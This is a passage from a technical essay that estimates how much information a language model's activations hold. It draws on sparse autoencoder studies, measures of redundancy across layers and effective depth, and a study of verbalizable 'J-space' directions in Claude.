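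The condition is much stricter if a decoder can take only one weighted sum of the coordinates for each feature, as a linear probe does. Garg and colleagues prove that the width must then grow almost as fast as $k^2$. A width proportional to $k^2 \log M$ is enough, and a width of at least roughly $(k^2/\log k)\log(M/k)$ is necessary. With 64 active features, $k^2$ is 4,096, which equals the whole width even before multiplying by the logarithm. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and a nonlinearity to the weighted sum hardly helps. These limits are relevant to transformers because later layers start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

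These guarantees cover even the least favourable combinations of features, and Shi and colleagues point out that average accuracy can be quite different. Suppose a million features have random directions and 64 are active, each with strength 1. The interference in a weighted sum then has a typical size of $\sqrt{63}/64 \approx 0.12$. If the reader counts a feature as present when the sum exceeds 0.6, false alarms will average less than one per activation, out of nearly a million absent features, and the reader will miss an active feature in about one activation in 25. Real features vary in strength, and weak ones would be harder to detect.

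### Repertoire and momentary content

How rich an activation is depends on both $M$, the number of features the model can represent, and $k$, the number active at once. We can call $M$ the repertoire and $k$ the momentary content. Usually $k$ is much smaller than $M$, just as a pianist seldom plays more than ten of a piano's 88 keys at once.

If every combination of $k$ features is equally likely, specifying which ones are active takes

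$$\log_2\binom{M}{k} \approx k\log_2\frac{M}{k} + 1.44\,k \ \text{ bits},$$

less a few bits. If one feature out of a million is active, this is 20 bits. If the model has only 64 features and all of them are always active, it is zero. With 64 active out of a million, it is about 980 bits. Doubling the repertoire to two million adds only 64 bits, whereas doubling the momentary content to 128 brings the total to about 1,835.

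The strengths of active features also carry information. If the system can distinguish eight levels of strength, each active feature supplies 3 more bits, and the total for 64 active features out of a million is about 1,170 bits. This is under 2% of the nominal capacity of an activation with 4,096 coordinates. Conveying that much information would take about 390 tokens of ordinary prose, at 3 bits per token.

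The formula is nearly the same as the one in the compressed-sensing condition, so the condition also limits the information to at most a fixed number of bits per coordinate. The 980 bits come to 0.24 bits per coordinate, compared with the 1.2 that Kuratov and colleagues reached by packing text into a vector.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers don't know a language model's features in advance. The usual way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how they trained a large collection of these for Google's Gemma 3 models:

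1. Run the language model on text and record its activations at one layer, rescaled so that their average squared length is 1.
2. For each entry in the dictionary, compute a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. Set the score to zero if it is below that entry's threshold.
3. Multiply each remaining score by the entry's direction, add up the results, and add a constant vector. The sum is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
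4. Adjust all the weights, thresholds and constants by gradient descent to reduce

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(n - k^*)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of active entries, $k^*$ is a target that the researcher chooses, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly training enforces it.

Some earlier autoencoders enforced sparsity by penalising the total strength of the active entries instead of their number. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, keep the $k$ highest scores and set the rest to zero.

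Researchers commonly measure how much a reconstruction loses in two ways. One is the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the reconstruction's average squared error by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. The other is the increase in the language model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which metrics are reliable.

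### The count with published values

A dictionary of a million entries is at the upper end of published sizes, and 64 active features is an ordinary number. Qwen-Scope has 65,536 entries for Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, with 50 or 100 features active at once. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million entries, with target numbers of active features between 10 and 150. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends 262,000 entries with 30 to 60 active features for most users. Google's earlier *Gemma Scope* has dictionaries of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) entries for Gemma 2 9B.

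The table below repeats the calculation for measured or published settings. The settings for Gemma 2 2B (2,304 coordinates) come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), and the Qwen3-8B setting with 87 active features comes from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

| Model | Dictionary | Active | Bits for which features | Bits including strength | Share of nominal capacity |
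|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed values | 1,000,000 | 64 | 980 | 1,170 | 1.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 16,384 | 38 | 383 | 497 | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 16,384 | 76 | 694 | 922 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 50 | 586 | 736 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 87 | 952 | 1,213 | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 100 | 1,075 | 1,375 | 2.1% |

The published settings give between about 500 and 1,400 bits, and the assumed values fall within this range. In the two Gemma 2 rows, the dictionary leaves 22.6% of the variance unexplained with 38 active entries and 18.6% with 76.

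### Why the count is too high for what the dictionary captures

The formula assumes that every combination of features is equally likely. But features occur at very unequal rates, and many occur together.

Suppose that half of the 64 active features always come from a group of 1,000 common ones, and the other half come from the remaining 999,000. Specifying the active features then takes about 720 bits instead of 980. Co-occurrence can reduce the number much more. If the million features always appeared in fixed bundles of eight, specifying the active ones would mean choosing eight bundles out of 125,000, which takes only about 120 bits. Fixed bundles are an extreme case, but a text about the Eiffel Tower probably activates features for Paris, France, landmarks and tourism, and each of these makes the others more likely.

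The input bound implies a large effect. The measurements on Gemma 2 2B used passages of 128 tokens, which supply at most about 384 bits at 3 bits per token. The formula gives 694 bits for specifying which features are active, not counting their strengths. Most of the combinations it counts therefore never occur in ordinary text of this length.

### Why it may be too low for the whole activation

The count leaves out the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, which could hold a lot of information. Suppose this part is 20% of the variance in a 4,096-coordinate activation, spread evenly over the coordinates, and random disturbances are 5% of the variance. Its signal-to-noise ratio is then 4, and the noise formula allows up to $2{,}048 \times \log_2 5 \approx 4{,}760$ bits, four times the estimate for the features themselves. This is only a ceiling, and the input bound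 is far below it for short texts, but it shows that a small share of the variance doesn't imply a small share of the bits.

Allowing more active features reduces the unexplained part of an activation only slowly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the residual error for Gemma 3 1B, with a dictionary of 8,192 entries, fell from 0.28 to 0.20 as the number of active features rose from 32 to 128. Some of what remains may be features too rare for the dictionary to include. McDougall and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and list measuring this loss as an open problem. The remaining error may also include structure that no sum of fixed directions can represent, which some researchers call "dark matter".

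The part of the activations missing from the reconstructions seems to matter little for predicting the next token. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* covers a dictionary of 16,384 entries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It lists the language model's average loss as 2.94 with the original activations, 3.05 with the reconstructions, and 12.44 with the activations removed. The reconstructions therefore keep 99% of the reduction in loss that the activations provide. This comparison is generous, since the model without these activations does no better than guessing uniformly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens, which would give a loss of about 12.45. In absolute terms, the reconstructions raise the loss by 0.11 nats, or about 0.16 bits, per token.

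These losses are averages over ordinary text. Omitting a detail that affects the next token once in a thousand positions would hardly change them, but someone who asked the model about that detail might still find it missing from the reconstruction.

### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Researchers choose the dictionary size and the target number of active features before training. McDougall and colleagues used the same settings for all five Gemma 3 models, up to a million entries with 150 active. At that largest setting, the formula gives about 2,600 bits, including strengths, for both the smallest model, which has 640 coordinates, and the largest, which has 5,376. For the smallest, $k\ln(M/k)$ is about 1,330, more than twice its number of coordinates. The compressed-sensing condition fails for this model unless the constant is above 2, so many different sets of 150 features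 might account for the same activation equally well.

The number of active features can also change without much effect on the reconstruction. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for the Qwen3 models with 80 or 160 active features. Going from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained, although it generally improved next-token predictions. With a dictionary of 65,536 features, specifying which ones are active takes 885 bits when there are 80 and 1,614 bits when there are 160.

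Larger dictionaries also have a problem called feature splitting. An entry that stands for dogs in a small dictionary may become separate entries for terriers, poodles and guide dogs in a larger one. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature, so going from 16,384 entries to $2^{20}$ adds 384 bits when 64 features are active. Some of this gain may be real. If the activation distinguishes terriers from poodles, the small dictionary leaves that difference in the unexplained part, and the larger one moves it into the part that the formula counts. But a larger dictionary can also split a feature by distinctions that the model doesn't use. He and colleagues found that dictionaries with 65,536 entries recovered performance less stably than those with 16,384 on the outputs of attention layers, and suggest that splitting may be the reason.

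Some autoencoder entries are dead, meaning they never become active. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tripled the number of entries in a standard autoencoder for Qwen3-8B while keeping the same number active, and found that 89.4% of the entries were dead. If the original size was 65,536, the paper's main setting, only about 21,000 of the 197,000 entries were working. Using the nominal size in the formula would add about 3.2 bits per active feature by counting the dead entries.

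Good scores don't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features either. In Diminishing Returns of Data, an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.9% of the next-token loss after training on the full data, and one trained on a hundredth of the data recovered 98.4%. According to the paper, such functional similarity does not guarantee that the features are reproducible. Shi and colleagues mention that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

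The assumption of one direction per feature also does not always hold. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. Suppose a model represents a quantity as a position on a circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with ten directions, with two neighbouring ones active at a time. The formula gives 45 possible pairs, or 5.5 bits, but only the ten neighbouring pairs occur, so the choice carries 3.3 bits. Part of an apparently large repertoire could be one curved feature that the autoencoder has split into several directions.

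### Counting effective features by entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use entropy to avoid counting dictionary entries that hardly matter. They run an autoencoder on many samples and add up how strongly each entry $i$ is active across all of them. Dividing by the total for all entries gives a share $p_i$, and the number of effective features is

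$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

This is the same calculation as the effective number of directions from von Neumann entropy, but with shares of activity in place of shares of variance. $F$ therefore equals the number of entries if their shares are equal and is smaller otherwise. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

Bereska and colleagues first tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, where it correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the models' weights. They then used networks trained on simple logical tasks to see whether the count depends on dictionary size. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, it kept rising at every size they tried, which they attribute to feature splitting.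 They compare this to a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter.

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active at some point in one feed-forward layer. Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features for this layer in their text, but one of their figures shows a peak there of 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. Both numbers imply heavy superposition, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on either as an absolute count. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons, because it depends on the quality of the autoencoder and assumes that features contribute independently.

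They interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and appeal to Shannon's source coding theorem. That theorem sets a lower limit on the average number of bits needed to encode a series of symbols, and I don't think it applies to the number of neurons a network needs. They also describe $F$ as the effective size of the alphabet that the layer uses, which fits the formula better.

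The shares come from activity added up over all samples, so $F$ measures how many features are in use across the samples, not how much information a single activation holds. Suppose 5,600 features have equal shares, so that $F$ is 5,600 however many are active at once. If one feature is active at a time, identifying it takes 12.5 bits. If 64 are active in any combination, identifying them takes about 500 bits. If all 5,600 are always active at the same fixed strength, the activation never varies and holds no information.

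## Repetition across layers and token positions

The feature counts apply to a single activation, and the hypothetical fifty-layer model computes 50,000 activations while processing a thousand tokens. If each held the 1,170 bits estimated for 64 active features, multiplying would give 58.5 million bits in total. At 3 bits per token, the text supplies only 3,000 bits, so the multiplication counts the same information nearly 20,000 times.

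The input bound already rules out the larger figure. How the repetition arises still matters, because someone who found that a single activation contains too little information for the ineffability argument might hope to find more in the whole table of activations across layers and token positions.

### Adding layers

Let $R_\ell$ be the row of the table at layer $\ell$, that is, the activations at all positions. The entropy of all the rows together is the entropy of the bottom row plus whatever each later row adds to those below it:

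$$H(R_0,\dots,R_L) = H(R_0) + H(R_1|R_0) + \dots + H(R_L|R_0,\dots,R_{L-1}).$$

Each layer computes its row from the row below, using fixed weights and no randomness, so every term after the first is zero. The tokens determine the starting vectors in the bottom row, so the total is at most $H(D)$. Similarly, if a spreadsheet has a column of prices, a second column showing those prices with 20% tax adds no information.

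A single position can still gain information because attention brings it in from other positions. Softmax gives every earlier position a weight above zero, so at least a trace of every earlier token can arrive in one step. If different prompts always lead to different activations, the activation at the end of a 50-token prompt goes from holding at most 17 bits to holding the prompt's full 150. The activations at all positions taken together gain nothing, since the other positions already held those bits.

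### Why successive activations look alike

Each layer adds an update to a running sum, so most of the vector carries over. Suppose an activation has four coordinates and the next layer adds a small update:

$$(3,\,-4,\,12,\,0) + (0,\,1,\,0,\,2) = (3,\,-3,\,12,\,2).$$

The update is 17% as long as the vector it changes, and the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.985.

Suppose each coordinate of the first activation can take 32 equally likely values, and each coordinate of the update can be −1, 0, 1 or 2. The first activation carries 20 bits and the update at most 8, so the pair carries at most 28 bits. Counting two activations of 20 bits each would give 40. If the layer computed the update from this activation alone, the pair carries only 20 bits, because the update adds bits only when attention brings in information from another position.

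Cosine similarity is also an unreliable measure of shared information. If a layer used one fixed rotation to turn every activation by 90 degrees, the cosine similarity between its input and output would be zero, but the information would be unchanged. A small update would barely change the similarity, but it could carry many bits if the system can distinguish small differences.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured the similarity between layers in 16 models. They ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each model and averaged the activations over positions, which gave one vector per passage and layer. They then compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that equals 1 when one layer's vectors are a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Their effective depth is the number of layers divided by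 a weighted sum of these scores, which simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\text{CKA}(H_\ell,H_m)},$$

where $H_\ell$ is the set of vectors at layer $\ell$. This is 1 if all the layers are identical and $L$ if they have nothing in common.

Even a model whose updates were all unrelated to one another would have a low effective depth. Layer 16 is the sum of 16 updates, and layer 32 contains the same 16 plus 16 more. If the updates are equally large and uncorrelated, the similarity between layer $\ell$ and a later layer $m$ is $\ell/m$, which is one half for layers 16 and 32. The average over all pairs is then just above one half, and the effective depth is $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 however many layers the model has.

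In the models with at least 7 billion parameters, which had 32 to 64 layers, the effective depth was between 1.15 and 2.30. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 1.5, compared with a reference value of 1.94 for uncorrelated updates. Fifteen of the 16 models were below their reference values, mainly because their updates resemble one another. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below its reference value when the researchers normalised each token's vector before averaging.

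Models with random weights scored about as low as trained ones, so the running sum itself produces most of the similarity. Gahtan and colleagues warn that a score of 1.5 doesn't mean the model uses only one or two of its layers. The score isn't a count of independent copies either, since it came to only about a quarter of the true number when they tested the measure on synthetic layers that were independent of one another.

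### Whether the same features stay active

A feature that one layer writes into the residual stream should remain there until another layer removes it. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested this by training a single sparse autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a model. Each token's activation at each layer was a separate training example, so all layers shared one dictionary. They mainly used Pythia models and allowed 32 features to be active at a time. They expected features to switch on at one layer and stay on in later layers.

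Activations at adjacent layers were similar, more so in larger models. But for any one token, a feature was usually active at a single layer, and that layer varied between tokens. Over ten million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a given feature was active was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together. For one token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's total variance.

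For the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the dictionary had 32,768 entries. Specifying 32 active ones takes about 362 bits, so treating the six layers as independent gives about 2,170 bits. If the same features had been active at every layer, specifying them once would have been enough. The results were closer to the independent case, but 2,170 bits is still an overcount, because the activations at one layer determine which features are active at the next.

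The autoencoders may have exaggerated the switching. Replacing a Pythia activation with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.40 to 0.57 nats per token, compared with 0.11 for the Gemma 2 2B dictionary on Neuronpedia. Directions could also drift between layers, so that one property has different dictionary entries at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this drift by translating each layer's activations into the format of the last layer, but the results were similar.

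*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found most residual-stream features relatively unchanged across layers. That work involves training one dictionary per layer and looking for matching directions. Two dictionaries could have matching entries for "this is about a dog" even if those entries rarely activate on the same token, so the two findings need not conflict.

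A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note, avoids listing a persistent feature once per layer. As *fmxcoders* (2026) sets it out, the method computes one list of feature strengths $z$ from all the layers' activations $x_\ell$ and reconstructs every layer from that list:

$$z = \mathcal{S}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^\top x_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell z + b_\ell.$$

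$\mathcal{S}$ sets most entries to zero, and the matrices $E_\ell$ and $D_\ell$ let a feature have a different direction at each layer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this design removes duplicates and helps to separate features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify. A researcher could then apply the counting formula to one list per position instead of fifty. Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design but rejected it, partly because attention can make the information at one position differ substantially between early and late layers.

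### Deleting and swapping layers

If layers repeat one another's work, deleting one should have little effect on a model's predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then compared the predictions on a million tokens with the original ones. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, and swapping did less damage than deleting. Changing the first layer, however, was catastrophic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) likewise reports that deleting any layer except the first has a barely noticeable effect.

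Removing many layers can do more damage than removing one. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), removing a block of deep layers made accuracy on question-answering tests fall rapidly towards the level of guessing, but a small amount of further training repaired the damage. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) explains why single deletions are a poor guide to the effect of removing several layers. Removing one layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so the effects don't simply add up.

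Layers with similar activations may also perform different computations. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared ways of choosing which layer to remove from Qwen3-8B. Removing the layer that was most redundant according to CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, while removing the layer chosen by a test that swapped the positions of two layers raised it by only 2.5%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.) In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia copied one layer's weights over another's for all 276 pairs. The next-token probabilities changed by less than 0.10 nats on average for 98 pairs, but by 2.60 nats for the first two layers.

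These experiments measure how much a model's predictions depend on each update, but they give little evidence about how many bits an activation holds. A model with one layer missing is still a transformer, and there is no reason to expect it to start mapping different prompts to the same activation. Its final activation would then hold as much Shannon information about the text as before, even if its predictions got worse.

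### How much of their depth models use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied what the later layers do, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. Updates became much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the model and stayed small until the last few layers. In much of the first half, the updates tended to point against the existing vector, suggesting that they were erasing something, whereas in the second half they reinforced it.

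They then skipped a layer and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. For the token the model was predicting, nearly all layers mattered. When they skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the changes at later ones, layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for some at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the next-token prediction at its own position.

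Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. They defined effective depth as the point where a model stops composing new features and starts refining its prediction, which is a different measure from Gahtan and colleagues' score of the same name. They estimated it with three indicators. One was the layer where updates switch from erasing to reinforcing. The other two used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer's activation to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The table gives effective depth as a share of total depth for the instruction-tuned models on grade-school maths.

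| Model | Layers | Updates start to reinforce | Distance from final prediction halves | Top-five tokens start to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With each indicator, the point falls at a fairly stable fraction of the way up the layers across model sizes, but that fraction ranges from about 70% to over 90% depending on the indicator. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the indicators are somewhat unstable. In one reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters, the second indicator was 0.75 on a commonsense test but 0.07 on grade-school maths.

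They also found that models didn't use more of their depth for harder problems, and that models trained to reason at length didn't use more than their base versions. This may not hold after every kind of training. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), some GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a reasoning task used more layers to integrate information when the task was harder.

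Another test replaces a layer with its best linear approximation. Using a measure of this kind, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that 18 layers of a 32-layer model made a substantial difference and the other 14 did not. The 32-layer model still performed better than a 12-layer model whose layers all counted as effective.

### Neighbouring positions

Activations also overlap along a row. Since attention can't look ahead, the activation $a_t$ at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out for the last layer. If different prefixes also give different activations, then above the bottom layer

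$$H(a_t) = H(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad H(a_{t+1}|a_t) = H(x_{t+1}|x_1,\dots,x_t),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens. At 3 bits per token, activation 999 holds 2,997 bits and activation 1,000 holds 3,000, so moving one position to the right adds only 3. Summing over all thousand positions as if they were independent would give about 1.5 million bits.

The last activation, in the top-right cell, determines the prompt, and the prompt determines every other cell, so the top-right cell is as rich in the Shannon sense as the whole table. In Ji and colleagues' account, by contrast, many trajectories end in one attractor, so a trajectory holds more information than its end point.

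The equality again depends on unlimited precision. Nikolaou and colleagues' guarantee for their recovery algorithm holds only if any disturbance to an activation is less than half the smallest gap between the activations for two candidate tokens. Changing the third word of a long text might change the last token's activation by too little for any later layer to use.

### Stored keys and values

At each layer and position, the attention component computes three vectors from the activation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions so far. The better the match, the more of that position's value it adds to the current activation. Programs that run language models store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them.

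If keys and values were each as wide as the residual stream, the fifty-layer model would store about 410 million numbers for a thousand tokens, twice as many as the table. Many models store less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for example, has 28 attention heads for queries but only four for keys and values. However many numbers are stored, the keys and values are a function of the activations, so they hold at most the 3,000 bits of information in the text.

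The store matters when the text is too long for one activation. A 100,000-token document supplies 300,000 bits at the same rate, which can fit into keys and values spread over 100,000 positions. The store also makes details easier to retrieve. If asked for the third word of a passage, the model can attend directly to that position, even if the latest activation has no usable trace of the word. A report can therefore draw on much more than one activation. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping upper layers at earlier positions hardly affects later positions, which suggests that most of what later tokens use comes from the lower half of the stack, at least on their maths problems.

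### What repetition doesn't reduce

Suppose an activation holds 1,000 bits and the next 49 layers repeat it exactly. The fifty activations together hold 1,000 bits instead of 50,000, but a complete report on any one of them still has to convey 1,000 bits. The effective depth would be 1 whether the repeated vector held 1,000 bits or 3. So evidence of repetition undermines claims about how much information the whole table holds, but it doesn't show that a single activation holds little.

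A defender of the argument could reply that repetition is useful even when it adds no bits, because it protects information against errors. In the noise formula, a reader who averages $n$ copies with independent disturbances faces only $1/n$ of the noise power, so the capacity becomes

$$C = \frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{nS}{N}\right).$$

In the earlier example, one copy reliably carries 4,096 bits and four copies carry about 7,580, which is less than double for four times the space. The extra copies raise the maximum that a reader can recover without adding to what the text supplies.

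Successive layers also don't meet the formula's condition. An error that enters the running sum stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the copies share most of their disturbances. The repetition protects better against the failure of a single layer, as the deletion experiments show. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that language models use most of their layers somewhat like an ensemble that averages many estimates. If so, extra layers make a prediction more accurate without necessarily making the state richer.

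The defender's better reply is that activations change format between layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the gap between the closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B widened steadily with depth and had grown more than a hundredfold by the middle layer. Some of this growth only reflects the activation vectors getting longer, but later layers may also turn barely detectable differences into ones the model can use, which would increase usable information.

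Different layers may also make different things easy to read. In the example of the 1,024 towns, a linear probe might find the spelling of the name in an early layer and the hemisphere in a middle one, while no single layer makes both easy to read. Attention at each layer reads the keys and values from that same layer, so a model answering questions about the town could use the spelling at one depth and the hemisphere at another. The table therefore gives such a model more usable information than any one of its cells. It still holds only the 10 bits that identify the town, and a report of the town's name conveys all of them.

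## The part of the state that reports draw on

The estimates so far include every bit in an activation, whether or not it could influence a report. Ji and colleagues locate richness more narrowly, in working memory, and in their chain speech receives only the attractor that working memory settles into. A language model's activations also encode much that a report would rarely mention, such as the number of characters in the current line. If reports draw on only one part of an activation, the information in that part matters most for ineffability.

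In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to isolate this part of the state in the company's Claude models. Their figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless stated otherwise.

### The Jacobian lens

Their method looks for directions in the residual stream that dispose the model to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. It works as follows:

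1. Run the model on a text and pick one activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Calculate how much a tiny change in each of its coordinates would change each coordinate of the final-layer vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The resulting table of derivatives is called a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

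$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix. The product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a direction $v_w$ in the residual stream. Moving an activation along $v_w$ raises the score of token $w$ in an average context.
4. To read an activation, compute its inner product with every direction and rank the tokens by the result.

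Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates. Across many texts, a small increase in the first raises the score of "spider" by twice the increase, and a small increase in the second lowers the score by the size of the increase. The direction for "spider" is then (2, −1), and an activation of (3, 1) has a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

Averaging matters because an activation may make a word more likely in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps the general disposition to say the word if the occasion arises. For example, after the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

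The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged. It works nearly as well in late layers but fails in earlier ones, because the format of the model's activations changes with depth.

### An activation as a sum of words

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so sums of these directions can reproduce any activation exactly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, with positive strengths:

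$$h_\ell \approx \sum_w c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } c_w \text{ above zero}.$$

The J-space is the set of vectors that such a sum can produce, with $k$ usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the closest point to it in this set, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. The decomposition resembles a sparse autoencoder's, except that the dictionary comes from the vocabulary and is not trained to reconstruct activations.

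To count the active directions, they added directions one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. This control is needed because directions picked from a large meaningless set would also fit an activation to some extent. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 100,000 random directions would account for about half a percent of the squared length of an arbitrary activation, and the best 25 together for nearly a tenth.

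The median number of active directions was near zero in the first third of the layers and then levelled off at about 25. These directions never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the random control explained. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, notes that a tenth of the variance isn't necessarily a tenth of the information.

Several other measurements change at about the same depth, 38% of the way up the stack. From there to about 92%, the same words tend to stay at the top of the ranking over neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the top words become predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the band from 38% to 92% the workspace, after global workspace theory. Within it, the J-space directions for the whole vocabulary spread over most of the dimensions of the residual stream, but only about 25 are active at once. The features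 of a sparse autoencoder are also numerous, with few active at any one time.

### Which part changes the answer

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on whether the J-space component matters more for reports than the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the internal representation of the chosen item for that of another item in the category that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. A swap counted as successful if the new item became one of the five most likely answers.

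They represented each concept by the average activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about…" that concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space component, built from 16 directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

A second experiment used 90 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. An exchange counted as a success only if the model's top answer became the one that fits the new intermediate step.

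| What they exchanged | Naming an item | Question with an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The pure directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the remainder's small effect passes through the J-space. Exchanging the remainder can lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, and when the researchers prevented this, nearly all the effect disappeared.

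The first column is less surprising than it looks. Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect them to control which word it says. In that experiment, they also rescaled every change to the same size, which made the J-space component stronger relative to the remainder than it normally is. The second column is better evidence that the J-space has a special role, because the method doesn't require unspoken intermediate steps to use directions chosen for speech.

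Reports can also draw on the J-space at earlier positions. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the activations for a user message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. The model named the right concept in most trials, but it didn't start saying the word at other points. When they disabled the 1% of attention heads in the band that most strongly copy J-space content between positions, the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads didn't reduce it.

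Reports about experience depend on the J-space too. The researchers asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position in the first third of the band. The text remained fluent but became detached and mechanical. The same happened when the model described someone waiting by the phone for bad news, so the effect isn't specific to the model's descriptions of itself.

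### How many ideas fit

Twenty-five active directions may not represent 25 separate ideas. For example, the directions for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" all became active after the model read the single word "shark".

For a more practical measure of capacity, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present, however long the list grew, and only one or two were present at a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet. The lens was apparently detecting the category, which the model represents through the words that belong to it.

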